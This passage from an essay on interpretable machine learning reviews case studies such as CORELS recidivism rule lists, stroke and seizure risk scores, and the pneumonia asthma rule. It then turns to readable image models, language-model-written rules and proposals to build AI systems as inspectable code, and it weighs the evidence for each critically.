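CORELS produced this list or a similar one in seven of the ten cross-validation rounds, and added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 in the other three. The lists had a mean test accuracy of 66.5 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS when a score of 5 or more was counted as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy varied by almost two points between rounds, so the half-point lead is too small to show that the lists are more accurate. Eight other learning methods, including random forests and support vector machines, also did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy.

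COMPAS was a weak baseline, however. A CORELS list that used only age and prior convictions was about as accurate, and in 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid matched COMPAS with a logistic regression on the same two features. CORELS was also trained on the county's own records, while COMPAS was a ready-made product. The near-tie with the random forest is better evidence, but the forest ran with default settings and used only 13 yes/no features, with age cut into five bands. It might have done better with exact ages and conviction counts.

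ProPublica's data labels people by whether they were charged again, so the label depends on whom the police catch as well as on who reoffends. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also shows that the journalists left people without a new charge out of the two-year file if they could not follow them for two years, but mistakenly kept people with a new charge who should have been left out on the same grounds. This raised the share of reoffenders from about 36 per cent to 45 per cent. Correcting the mistake would raise the accuracy of always predicting "no" from 55 to 64 per cent. The rule list's accuracy would change too, but its lead over that baseline would probably shrink.

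The list did help with the argument about race. Among people who were not charged again, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. CORELS never chose a rule that mentioned race, even when race was among the features. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had 4.4 past crimes against 2.6 for white defendants, so rules about age and convictions are enough to produce the difference. Someone who objects to the difference can point to the third rule and ask whether a court should count convictions that partly reflect where the police patrol. Angelino and colleagues say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, and did not recommend using them in court.

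The researchers also tested CORELS on police stops in New York, to predict which people stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. They compared it with another readable model, a points formula with three conditions that other researchers had simplified from a regression with 7,705 variables. The CORELS lists had three to six rules. Following any of them would have found at least 40 per cent of the weapons by searching well under a quarter of the people. Using the points formula would have meant searching more than 30 per cent to find about as many weapons as the best list. But the police had frisked or searched everyone in this data, so nobody knows how either model would perform on people officers chose not to frisk or search.

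### Stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation

Doctors use a hand-designed score called CHADS₂ to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tried to learn a replacement from the insurance records of 12,586 patients, 14 per cent of whom had a stroke within a year of diagnosis.

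Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, first collects the conditions and pairs of conditions that are common in the data, about 2,200 in this case. It then gives each possible list a probability proportional to the product of two numbers. One is a prior, set here to favour lists of about three rules with about one condition each. The other is the likelihood, which measures how well the list separates the classes. A group of patients with *s* strokes and *h* without contributes

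*s*! × *h*! / (*s* + *h* + 1)!

If eight patients, four of whom had strokes, are treated as a single group, the likelihood is 1/630. A rule that separates the two classes perfectly raises it to 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. A rule that produces two evenly mixed groups lowers it to 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900, so the likelihood penalizes useless rules even before the prior is applied.

There are far too many lists to score them all. The program therefore moves through them at random, adding, removing or shifting one rule at a time, and accepts changes in such a way that it visits probable lists more often. After at least 50,000 steps it returns the most probable list it has seen among those of typical length. The search is not greedy, but unlike CORELS it does not prove that its list is the best. One of the cross-validation rounds gave this list:

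| Condition, tried in order | Risk of stroke within a year (%) |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9 |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8 |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8 |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8 |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0 |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6 |
| Everyone else | 8.7 |

The first three rules are mostly signs of an earlier stroke, in order of severity. The algorithm selected them from more than 4,000 drugs and diagnoses without anyone marking them as relevant, though people had already converted the raw claims into named conditions.

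| Method | AUC, all patients | AUC, men only |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Logistic regression with a penalty on its weights | 0.767 | 0.739 |
| Bayesian rule list | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | 0.730 |
| CART | 0.704 | 0.581 |

On the full data, the rule list did clearly better than CHADS₂ and the greedy tree, and came within 0.018 of the forest. Among the 4,218 men, it barely beat CHADS₂ and scored 0.035 below the forest. The comparison with CHADS₂ also favours the list because the list learned from the same insurance database that supplied the test patients, whereas researchers had calibrated CHADS₂ on 1,733 older Medicare patients. Letham and colleagues could match the forest by averaging the predictions of all the lists the program had visited, but they note that the average is no longer readable. They tested the list only on past records.

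The same program also solved the tic-tac-toe problem on which Schwartz and colleagues' trees did badly. In every round it found the eight winning lines and made no mistakes, while CART was right 90 per cent of the time and a random forest 99 per cent. The program was partly helped by its prior, which favoured about eight rules with three conditions each.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, the project also tested a rule learner, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

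The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death fit the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because hospitals would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

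A test set from the same hospitals could not have exposed the model's error in rating asthmatics as low-risk. Suppose 5 per cent of asthmatics die with intensive care and 11 per cent of all patients die. A model that rates asthmatics as low-risk then matches the test data better than one that rates them as high-risk, so correcting the model lowers its measured accuracy. The relevant figure is the death rate among asthmatics who stay at home, which the records do not contain. The error was easy to recognise because the rule was readable and plainly counterintuitive.

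The project dropped the neural networks, which had presumably also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found, such as a lower risk for pregnant women if they too received extra care. They chose logistic regression for the planned clinical trial, although it was less accurate. It had learned the same pattern for asthma, but they could change that weight by hand.

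That worry was justified. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, a predecessor of the EBM, on 14,199 patients from the project. It found the asthma pattern again, along with two more suspicious patterns in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, adds heart disease to the list and states that the original rule learner had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. People who had read and corrected every rule in the 1990s would therefore still have missed those two patterns, because a small model leaves out much of what is in the data.

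The additive model also revealed a quirk in the heart-rate records. Its curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when Caruana and colleagues investigated, they found no recorded heart rates in that range. Hospital staff had entered normal heart rates as 0, as they did when they had not measured the heart rate.

On this dataset the readable model had an AUC of 0.858, higher than a random forest (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). But it had 56 curves and heat maps, so reading it took far longer than reading a rule list. Deleting the asthma curve stops the model from directly lowering an asthmatic's predicted risk, but related features such as wheezing can still carry some of the same information. The true risk for untreated asthmatics has to come from doctors, because it can't be estimated from the patients in the data.

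### A points score for seizures

Patients with brain injuries can have seizures with no visible signs. Continuous electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, detects them, but it is expensive and specialists must read the recordings. Struck, Ustun and colleagues used 5,427 recordings from three hospitals to learn a score called 2HELPS2B, which estimates a patient's risk of seizures (*Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, 2017).

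A points score is a close relative of a rule list. Each item is a yes/no condition that a person can check, but every condition that holds adds to the total, not only the first. This one has six items:

- brief rhythmic discharges (2 points)
- discharges or slow waves of certain kinds on one side of the brain, or independently on both (1 point)
- isolated spikes typical of epilepsy (1 point)
- any repeating pattern faster than two per second (1 point)
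- extra sharp or fast activity on top of a repeating pattern (1 point)
- any earlier seizure (1 point)

| Total | Predicted risk (%) | Patients who had seizures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 27 | 34 |
| 3 | 50 | 52 |
| 4 | 73 | 71 |
| 5 | 88 | 84 |
| 6 | over 95 | 92 |

The predicted risks follow the formula 1/(1 + e^(3 − total)), so the model is a logistic regression whose weights are small whole numbers. The learning program, RiskSLIM, searches for the best such regression with at most six items. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression after training gave almost the same AUC (0.821, against 0.819 for 2HELPS2B), but its predicted risks were off by 8.9 per cent on average, compared with 2.7 per cent for 2HELPS2B. A regression with 21 variables and no rounding reached an AUC of 0.837, which is 0.018 higher than 2HELPS2B, but Struck and colleagues did not test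 a forest or a neural network. Certified reviewers had also done much of the interpretation before learning began, by turning each EEG trace into standard named patterns, and the program received only those patterns.

In a second study, *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh and colleagues (2020) checked the score on past patients from six centres. The resulting guide recommends one hour of monitoring for a score of 0, 12 hours for a score of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher scores.

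Kingery reports in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* that after two hospitals had used the scorecard for a year, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6 per cent, enough to monitor nearly three times as many patients, and the hospitals had saved $6.1 million. Four more hospitals had adopted it by then. The source is a press release from Duke, Rudin's university, and two of the scorecard's developers worked at the first two hospitals. *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (Duke Today, 2025) claims that hospitals everywhere use the scorecard and that it saves lives. Shorter monitoring could save lives by freeing machines for other patients, but the press release gives figures only for monitoring time and money.

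The score had a smaller effect at a hospital system that had no part in developing it. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added 2HELPS2B to the EEG reports at three campuses in Texas in January 2025, hoping to cut monitoring of low-risk patients by 30 per cent. They report a cut of 22.5 per cent, but that figure matches only a comparison of December with February. Their averages for each score show a smaller reduction.

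| Score | Hours before | Hours after | Recommended hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 (14 patients) | 16.4 (16 patients) | 1 |
| 1 | 27.6 (22) | 22 (47) | 12 |
| 2 | 30.8 (9) | 26 (38) | 24 |

Average monitoring time, weighted by the number of patients, fell 15 per cent, from 26.6 to 22.6 hours. Patients with a score of 0 were still monitored for 16 times as long as recommended. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that doctors kept monitoring some patients for other reasons, such as heavy sedation or the need to judge the chance of recovery after a cardiac arrest. So a doctor can understand a score and still have good reason to overrule it. All 18 patients who had seizures after the change had scored above 2, which is reassuring, although shorter monitoring leaves less time to detect a seizure.

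*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*, a conference abstract about another hospital, reports that after doctors there adopted the score, monitoring became shorter for high-risk patients too, and the hospital detected noticeably fewer seizures among them. The sample was too small to tell whether the shorter monitoring was the cause.

### Two rules for home-equity credit

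In 2018 the credit-score company FICO ran a public competition for explainable models. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) describes the competition's data as covering about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, each labelled by whether they fell at least 90 days behind on repayments.

IBM entered a rule set learned with Dash and colleagues' column generation method. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), it had two rules of three conditions each and was 72 per cent accurate, while the best model of any kind reached about 74 per cent. For 10,000 applicants, the rule set would make about 2,800 mistakes and the best model about 2,600. This two-point gap is smaller than the one between Schwartz and colleagues' best tree and their black box on the same data, though the test samples differ.

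The entry won first place in the competition's empirical evaluation. FICO's judges, data scientists who knew the field, saw each model's explanations but not its predictions, which they had to work out. Two short rules are nearly ideal for that task, so the prize is evidence that people could follow the model but little evidence about whether it was the best model for lending.

*An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes another transparent entry, a two-layer additive model, and repeats the common claim that most algorithms perform almost equally well on data of this kind. It also raises the concern that a lender may not want to publish a readable model that predicts well, because anyone could copy it.

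A later paper on the same data, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), adds short rules that summarise a model's behaviour. One applicant's rule comes with the statement that the model had rated all 700 earlier applicants who met its conditions as high-risk. The statement describes the model's ratings accurately, but many of those applicants may have repaid, because even the best models are wrong about a quarter of the time.

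The credit data also contains a column called "ExternalRiskEstimate", which resembles a credit score. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* removed it because it made explanations more opaque. A rule that tests this column is short, but an applicant who fails it learns only that another score was too low. As with the asthmatics, past decisions also shaped the labels, because a lender sees repayments only from people it has lent to.

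### How these cases came to be published

The cases show that accurate readable models exist for some important problems, that hospitals will adopt one, and that reading a model can reveal a fault that isn't apparent from its test score. They are weak evidence of how often a readable model is as accurate as a black box. Rudin is a co-author of the recidivism, stroke and first seizure papers, and Caruana and colleagues were presenting their own method, so cases where the readable model did worse may have gone unpublished here too.

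The researchers on the pneumonia project found one such loss on another of their datasets, where the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. They had a reason to report this gap, because they had set out to compare methods for a clinical trial.

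## Demonstrations on images and text

The models in the case studies all used columns that already had a meaning, such as age, prior convictions or a named EEG pattern. Photographs have no such columns. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and horses, stores each picture as 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A rule about pixel 400 would mean nothing to a reader, because that pixel may show fur in one photograph and sky in the next. A person or an algorithm first has to turn the pixels into features that mean the same thing in every picture.

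Text is easier to classify with rules than images are, because a word such as "dreadful" means much the same in any film review. A single word can still mislead, as in "not dreadful", and a rule learner has to choose among tens of thousands of words.

Researchers have tried building rules directly on the raw bits, training a network to detect concepts that people have named, attaching a tree to a network's own features, and asking a language model to write the rules.

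### Tsetlin machines

Ole-Christoffer Granmo introduced the Tsetlin machine in 2018. It learns many AND rules, called clauses, each requiring some binary features to be 1 and others to be 0. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025) explains that half of the clauses for a class count towards it and half count against it. The machine adds up these counts for each class and predicts the class with the highest total.

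Training needs no gradient. Each clause has a counter for every condition it could include, and a condition belongs to the clause while its counter is in the upper half of its range. In *torchtsetlin*, Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026) give the rules for moving the counters. For a clause that counts towards a class, they are:

- If the clause applies to an example of its class, raise the counter of each condition the example meets, with probability (*s* − 1)/*s*, and lower the counter of each condition it fails, with probability 1/*s*.
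- If the clause does not apply to an example of its class, lower each of its counters with probability 1/*s*.
- If the clause applies to an example of another class, raise the counters of missing conditions that the example fails. Once the clause includes one of them, it no longer applies to that example.

The user sets *s*, and higher values give longer clauses.

Suppose a clause that counts towards "full" in the café diary has only the condition "weekend". It applies to Saturday, which was dry, cool and full, so training tends to raise the counters for "dry", "cool" and "weekend". It also applies to Sunday, which was wet, cool and not full, so training raises the counters for the conditions that Sunday fails, which are "dry", "above 18 °C" and "weekday". Only "dry" is in both lists, so it will usually join the clause first. The clause then becomes "dry and weekend", one of the two rules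 in the café's rule set.

A second setting, *T*, keeps the clauses from all learning the same pattern. For an example of the right class with a current total of *v*, training updates each clause with probability (*T* − *v*)/(2*T*). With *T* = 50, the probability is 50 per cent at a total of 0, 20 per cent at a total of 30, and zero at 50 or above. Training therefore concentrates on examples that few clauses recognise.

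This method can solve a problem that greedy trees fail on. Thambawita and colleagues generated examples with 12 features, where the label was 1 when exactly one of the first two features was 1, as in the eight-row table. They added noise to 40 per cent of the training labels. The machine still recovered the two correct rules and classified all the clean test data correctly.

A convolutional Tsetlin machine classifies images with clauses that each describe a small patch. A clause applies if any patch in the picture matches it. A 28 × 28 pixel picture contains 361 overlapping patches of 10 × 10 pixels, and a clause that describes a curved stroke can match one in any of them. With 2,000 clauses per class, Thambawita and colleagues reached 99.11 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 90.06 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.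 Without patches, accuracy on MNIST was 97.90 per cent.

Photographs are much harder. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) reports 60 to 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a single convolutional machine, and 82.8 per cent for an ensemble, the best Tsetlin result at that time. Tsetlin machines came closer to neural networks on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Shende, Granmo and Helin, 2025) reports an F1 score of 86.56 per cent, compared with 88.07 for ResNet50, a standard neural network.

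Thambawita and colleagues classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. They represented each review by which of 5,000 words and word pairs it contained. With 10,000 clauses per class, the machine was 88.29 per cent accurate. ULMFiT, a neural language model that Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published in 2018, had already reached about 95 per cent on the same reviews.

On the digits, Tsetlin machines come close to meeting all three conditions for learning from labels alone. They learned their rules without using hand-written rules or a black-box model. People chose only the brightness cut-off, the patch size and settings such as *s* and *T*.

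### Logic-gate networks

A logic-gate network has layers of gates, each of which takes two bits and returns one. There are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR (exactly one input is 1). *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) trains such networks by gradient descent, using a soft version of every gate. Soft XOR, for example, is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Each position in the network starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 gates, and training adjusts the weights.

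With inputs of 0.9 and 0.8, soft AND again gives their product, 0.72, and soft XOR gives 0.26. If a position has a weight of 70 per cent on AND and 30 per cent on XOR, its output is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.58. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent shifts weight towards AND. After training, every position keeps only its most probable gate. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

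In the original method, the connections between gates are random and fixed. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) reached 51.27 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way with 48,000 gates. Later methods also learn the connections, so they need far fewer gates. *LILogic Net* (2025) reached 52.27 per cent with 8,000 gates. On the easier MNIST digits, *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports 98.92 per cent with 16,000 gates.

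Petersen and colleagues made two changes that matter more for photographs. They arranged the gates in small trees that slide across the picture, like the patches of a convolutional Tsetlin machine. They also started each gate as a near-copy of its first input, so that information could pass through many layers before the gates had learned anything. Without this starting point, the accuracy of one network fell from 84.99 to 76.18 per cent. Their largest network, with 61 million gates, reached 86.29 per cent. Their larger networks first apply fixed edge and curvature detectors to the picture, so they do not fully meet the condition that no human designed the features.

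In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that widening the layers of logic-gate networks made the gate trees within a layer more alike. With 128 trees in the first layer, two trees differed on average in about three entries of their gates' truth tables, compared with fewer than two entries with 512 trees, by which point accuracy had levelled off. Choosing a different group of gates for each image raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 68.56 to 70.28 per cent at equal width. Park and colleagues acknowledge that logic-gate networks still predict less accurately than ordinary neural networks.

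Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026) write in *ResoLUT* that the 61-million-gate network is still the strongest logic network trained from scratch. They reached 95.66 per cent by replacing the layers of a trained neural network one at a time. Each new layer consists of lookup tables, which list an output for every combination of four input bits, and is trained to reproduce the output of the layer it replaces.

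The neural network also determines which bits each table reads. When Fojcik and colleagues chose the bits at random in one of their smaller models, accuracy fell by 15.6 points. The neural network had itself learned partly from the outputs of four larger networks. The 95.66 per cent result therefore shows that a logical model can store what a black box has learned, but it is not evidence that an algorithm could find such a model from labels alone.

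### Reading thousands of clauses or millions of gates

| Model | Size | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates with learned connections | 8,000 gates | 52.3 |
| Single convolutional Tsetlin machine | 20,000 clauses | 65 |
| Convolutional logic gates, medium | 3.1 million gates | 71.0 |
| Convolutional logic gates, largest | 61 million gates | 86.3 |
| Lookup tables copied from a neural network | 12.8 million tables | 95.7 |

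Every step in these models is simple enough to do by hand, but working out a single prediction from the 61-million-gate network at one gate per second, without a break, would take almost two years. The gates in the middle of the network also have no names, so someone who finished the calculation would know that the answer was "ship" but little about why. A logic-gate network of this size is therefore a black box in the sense used here. Petersen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Their aim was speed on cheap chips, and a network with 16 million gates classifies a picture in 24 billionths of a second.

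Tsetlin machines have a better claim to be readable, and their developers call them readable. Thambawita and colleagues describe a trained machine as a readable rule set. A person can certainly read a single clause. In the convolutional machines, one can draw a clause as a small picture showing which pixels must be light, which must be dark and which don't matter, and a reader may recognise the corner of a 7 in it.

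The difficulty is the number of clauses. At 40 clauses to a page, 20,000 would fill 500 pages, and the CIFAR-10 machine allowed up to about 64 conditions in each. A reader trying to understand a single prediction cannot ignore most of them either, because each Tsetlin clause adds only one count, or one weight, to a total that depends on all the other clauses that apply. In Rudin's loan example, by contrast, any one rule was enough to decide a case. Shende and colleagues combine clauses into summary pictures, which are easier to look at but can leave out the combination that decided a particular case.

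Accuracy falls quickly as the machines get smaller. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) compares two machines on an image task with ten classes. One had 1,000 clauses with 9,200 conditions in total and was 98.5 per cent accurate. The other had 200 clauses with 559 conditions, fewer than three per clause, and its clauses would fit on a few pages. Its average accuracy was 89 per cent, so it made about seven times as many mistakes.

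A program can formally verify a model in logical form, an advantage that does not depend on a human reader. Petersen and colleagues note that other researchers have converted neural networks into logic gates for this purpose. The program can try to prove, for example, that no change to a few pixels will alter a given prediction. This is useful for safety, but someone still has to state the property to be proved, and reading a model is valuable partly because it reveals faults nobody thought to check for, such as the asthma rule.

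### Trees on concepts that people have named

In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, in which a neural network estimates named concepts from an image, such as "has a black bill", and a second model predicts the class from those concepts alone. If an estimate is wrong, a person can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

The second model is often another neural network, which defeats part of the purpose. Schwartz and colleagues replaced it with one of their deferring trees and tested the result on CUB-200, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Their baseline predicted the species from 112 concepts using a two-layer network of about 60,000 parameters. Their system instead used a CART tree of depth eight, which can have up to 256 leaves, enough for every species. Some leaves deferred to another neural network, which identified the bird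 directly from the pixels.

The tree classified 57 per cent of the cases, and the tree and the pixel network together were as accurate as the baseline. For each bird that the tree classified, the path through the tree was a sufficient explanation, meaning that any photograph whose concepts follow the same path gets the same label.

Schwartz and colleagues illustrate this with two kingfishers. Both had a black bill and black upperparts, and neither had a black breast or an all-purpose bill. The tree then split on whether the back was grey, and it classified one bird as a green kingfisher. The other bird had a grey back, a forehead that was not grey and a dagger-shaped bill. Its path ended in a leaf that deferred to the pixel network, which correctly classified it as a belted kingfisher.

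The tree used concepts rounded to yes or no, while the baseline used scores between 0 and 1, which can carry extra information. For example, a detector might learn to give "black bill" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. The next network could use that difference to tell the species apart, even though it has nothing to do with how black the bill is. Rounding removes most of this hidden signal. Park and colleagues describe another way to put logic on top of concepts, called LogicCBM, which uses trainable logic gates.

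The algorithm learned the rules of the bird model's tree by itself, but people supplied the features, as they did for the soybean diseases and the EEG patterns. The creators of the CUB collection chose the attributes and paid crowd workers to mark them in every photograph. Each training picture comes with 112 concept labels in addition to its species. Koh and colleagues cleaned these labels by majority vote within each species, so if most photographs of crows showed black wings, they counted every crow as having them.

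The concept detector also stays opaque. In the bird experiment it was Inception v3, a large image network, and nobody can read how it decides that a bill is dagger-shaped. It might respond partly to water in the background, since many birds with such bills catch fish, and the tree's path would not show this. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a path can misdescribe the bird even when the final classification is right. If each concept were correct 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all eight concepts on a full path would be correct for only 66 per cent of birds.

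Some later bottleneck models don't need concept labels. In 2023 Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues asked a language model to list concepts for each class and used CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, to score how well each concept fits a picture. This saves crowd workers' time, but the concepts now come from black boxes trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and nobody has checked the concept scores picture by picture.

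### Trees built from a network's own features

Neural-backed decision trees, which Alvin Wan and colleagues published in 2020, are built from a trained image network and need no named concepts. The network's last layer holds a list of weights for each class, and classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tend to have similar lists. The method repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups of classes until they form one tree, and gives each group the average of the weight lists below it. To classify an image, it starts at the top of the tree and at each branching point chooses the group whose average list best matches the features the network calculated. Wan and colleagues then train the network further, with an extra penalty for taking a wrong branch.

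The trees lost less than one point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about two points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They are far more accurate than any tree on raw pixels because the network still does nearly all the computation. Each test in the tree compares hundreds of numbers that only the network can produce.

The tree shows the order in which the model narrows down its answer. If it separates animals from vehicles first and then classifies a horse as a lorry, a developer knows that the first step went wrong. But someone names the branches "animals" and "vehicles" after training. Wan and colleagues used a dictionary of word relations to propose names, then tested them on pictures of objects that were not in the training data. The names are a post-hoc explanation and need this kind of testing, because a branch named "animals" might actually separate outdoor scenes from roads.

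ProtoTree, by Meike Nauta, Ron van Bree and Christin Seifert, followed in 2021. At each branching point, the model checks whether part of the picture resembles a prototype, which the program displays as a patch from a training photograph. One tree with about 200 prototypes identified bird species in the CUB collection with about 82 per cent accuracy, without using the attribute labels. A reader can see that the model matched the new bird's wing to one in a training photograph, but not whether the match depends on colour, texture or shape. This is because a neural network measures the resemblance, and what it treats as similar may not look similar to a person.

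These trees come closer than concept bottlenecks to learning from class labels alone, although their networks are usually pretrained on other labelled photographs. But the network still computes the features, so only the last few steps of a long calculation are readable.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can write rules in ordinary prose, and another can apply them. Baker (2025), in *It's 2025*, calls this Narrative Learning. It works in rounds:

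1. The first set of instructions is simply to choose randomly.
2. A smaller language model, the "underling", reads the instructions and labels every example separately.
3. A stronger model, the "overseer", receives the scores and a few training examples of each kind of success and mistake. It then writes better instructions.
4. The process stops after three rounds without improvement on validation data.

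Individual sets of instructions varied a lot in quality, so Baker combined them in threes by majority vote. He tried every trio and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

Baker tested the method on tables, not on images or long texts. One set of instructions, for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, turned out to be an ordinary rule list:

- If the passenger has four or more siblings or spouses aboard, predict death.
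- Else if the passenger is male, boarded at Southampton and is at least 3.33 years old, predict death.
- Else if the passenger is female, boarded at Queenstown and paid less than 7.7, predict death.
- Else predict survival.

A few lines of code could apply this list without any language model. It is also easy to find faults in the list, such as its prediction that nearly all the men who boarded at Cherbourg or Queenstown survived, when most of them died.

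Much has been written about who survived the Titanic, so the overseer might have learned the answer from its training data. Baker therefore disguised the datasets, presenting Titanic passengers as patients receiving medical treatment, breast tumours as planets around other stars, and German borrowers as coral reefs. He also invented three small datasets that could not have been in any model's training data. The disguises make the test fairer, but they may replace helpful knowledge with misleading knowledge. For example, a model given passengers described as patients may use age as it would in a medical problem.

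| Dataset | Commonest class (%) | Best of six other readable methods (%) | Narrative Learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 46.3 | 76.5 | 78.4 |
| Breast tumours | 38.9 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| German credit | 69.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| Invented, no noise | 31.5 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Invented, 10% noise | 23.1 | 62.1 | 80.0 |
| Invented, 20% noise | 31.5 | 68.3 | 75.0 |

Baker concludes that language models have overtaken the other readable methods on five of the six datasets. The figures are too odd to support this. A method that always predicts the more common of two classes should be right about half the time or more, yet it scored below 50 per cent on five datasets. On the breast tumour data it scored 38.9 per cent, although 63 per cent of the tumours belong to the more common class. Logistic regression scored only 68.3 per cent on the invented dataset without noise, although a straight line separates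 its classes. The paper's text also reports perfect test accuracy on the dataset with 20 per cent noise, but its table gives 75 per cent.

Even if the figures were right, the competing methods were weak. On the same breast tumour data, Schwartz and colleagues' random forest was 95.9 per cent accurate.

A prose rule can be readable and still depend on who applies it for its meaning, as with "predict 1 if the values look unusually high overall". The Titanic list happens to avoid this problem. The underling is itself a black box, and replacing it with another model could change the predictions even if the instructions stay the same. Baker found that one small model, phi-4, could not follow the overseer's instructions correctly. He defines an explainable model as one whose instructions give a person the same results as the computer, but he did not ask people to apply the instructions. He measured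 only how varied the instructions' vocabulary was.

Code removes this ambiguity, because a program gives the same answer whoever runs it. In 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the model then works from the best ones. FunSearch was built for mathematical problems, but the same loop can search for a classifier if the score is accuracy on labelled data. The loop resembles EVOTER's evolution of rule sets, with a language model in place of random mutations. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and Frank Hutter used a related loop in 2023 to write code for new columns in a table, and kept a column only if it improved predictions in cross-validation. A person can read the code for each column, but the classifier that used the columns was usually a black box.

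Mia Chiquier, Utkarsh Mall and Carl Vondrick applied evolutionary search to images in 2024. Their language model repeatedly rewrote lists of visual attributes for each class, and a network that compares text with pictures scored the lists on labelled photographs. They withheld the class names so the language model could not recall what a species looks like. They also used artificial pictures of made-up classes, about which nothing had been written. They report that their method did better on both kinds of picture than earlier methods that used the class names. This is better evidence of learning from labels than the disguised tables, though the network that matches attributes to pictures is as opaque as the bird detector.

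A language model writes the rules in these systems, but it was trained on a vast amount of human text, which may include field guides, medical papers and even the test answers. Its role resembles that of the boosted ensembles that suggest cut-offs to GOSDT, since in both cases a black box proposes candidates and the labels are used to choose among them. The ensembles, however, were trained only on the same labelled table. When a language model proposes a good rule about birds, the labels may only have confirmed something an ornithologist had already written down.

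## Proposals to build large AI systems in readable form

In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and a computer scores them. Some AI safety researchers hope that people could build much larger AI systems in a similar way and then inspect them for dangerous behaviour. If algorithms can find readable classifiers that predict well, perhaps they can also find readable versions of more general systems, such as a household robot or a program that plays Go.

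### Writing an AI system as ordinary code

In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon (2024) propose building AI systems by having a language model suggest changes to a program's code, instead of adjusting a neural network's weights. Each suggestion, called a pull request, shows exactly which lines would change. Automatic tests, other language models and people would check it before it becomes part of the program.

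The finished system would be plain code, or a hybrid in which small neural networks handle narrow jobs. The language model that writes the code remains a black box, but it is not part of that system. If a program that scores job applications learned to mark women down, a reviewer could find the lines that respond to feminine words, delete them without retraining anything, and look up which change introduced them.

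Segerie and Gédéon call their reasoning speculative. They aim for many specialised programs that work together rather than a single general program. A housekeeping robot, for example, might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog.

### The arguments from Stockfish and Eureka

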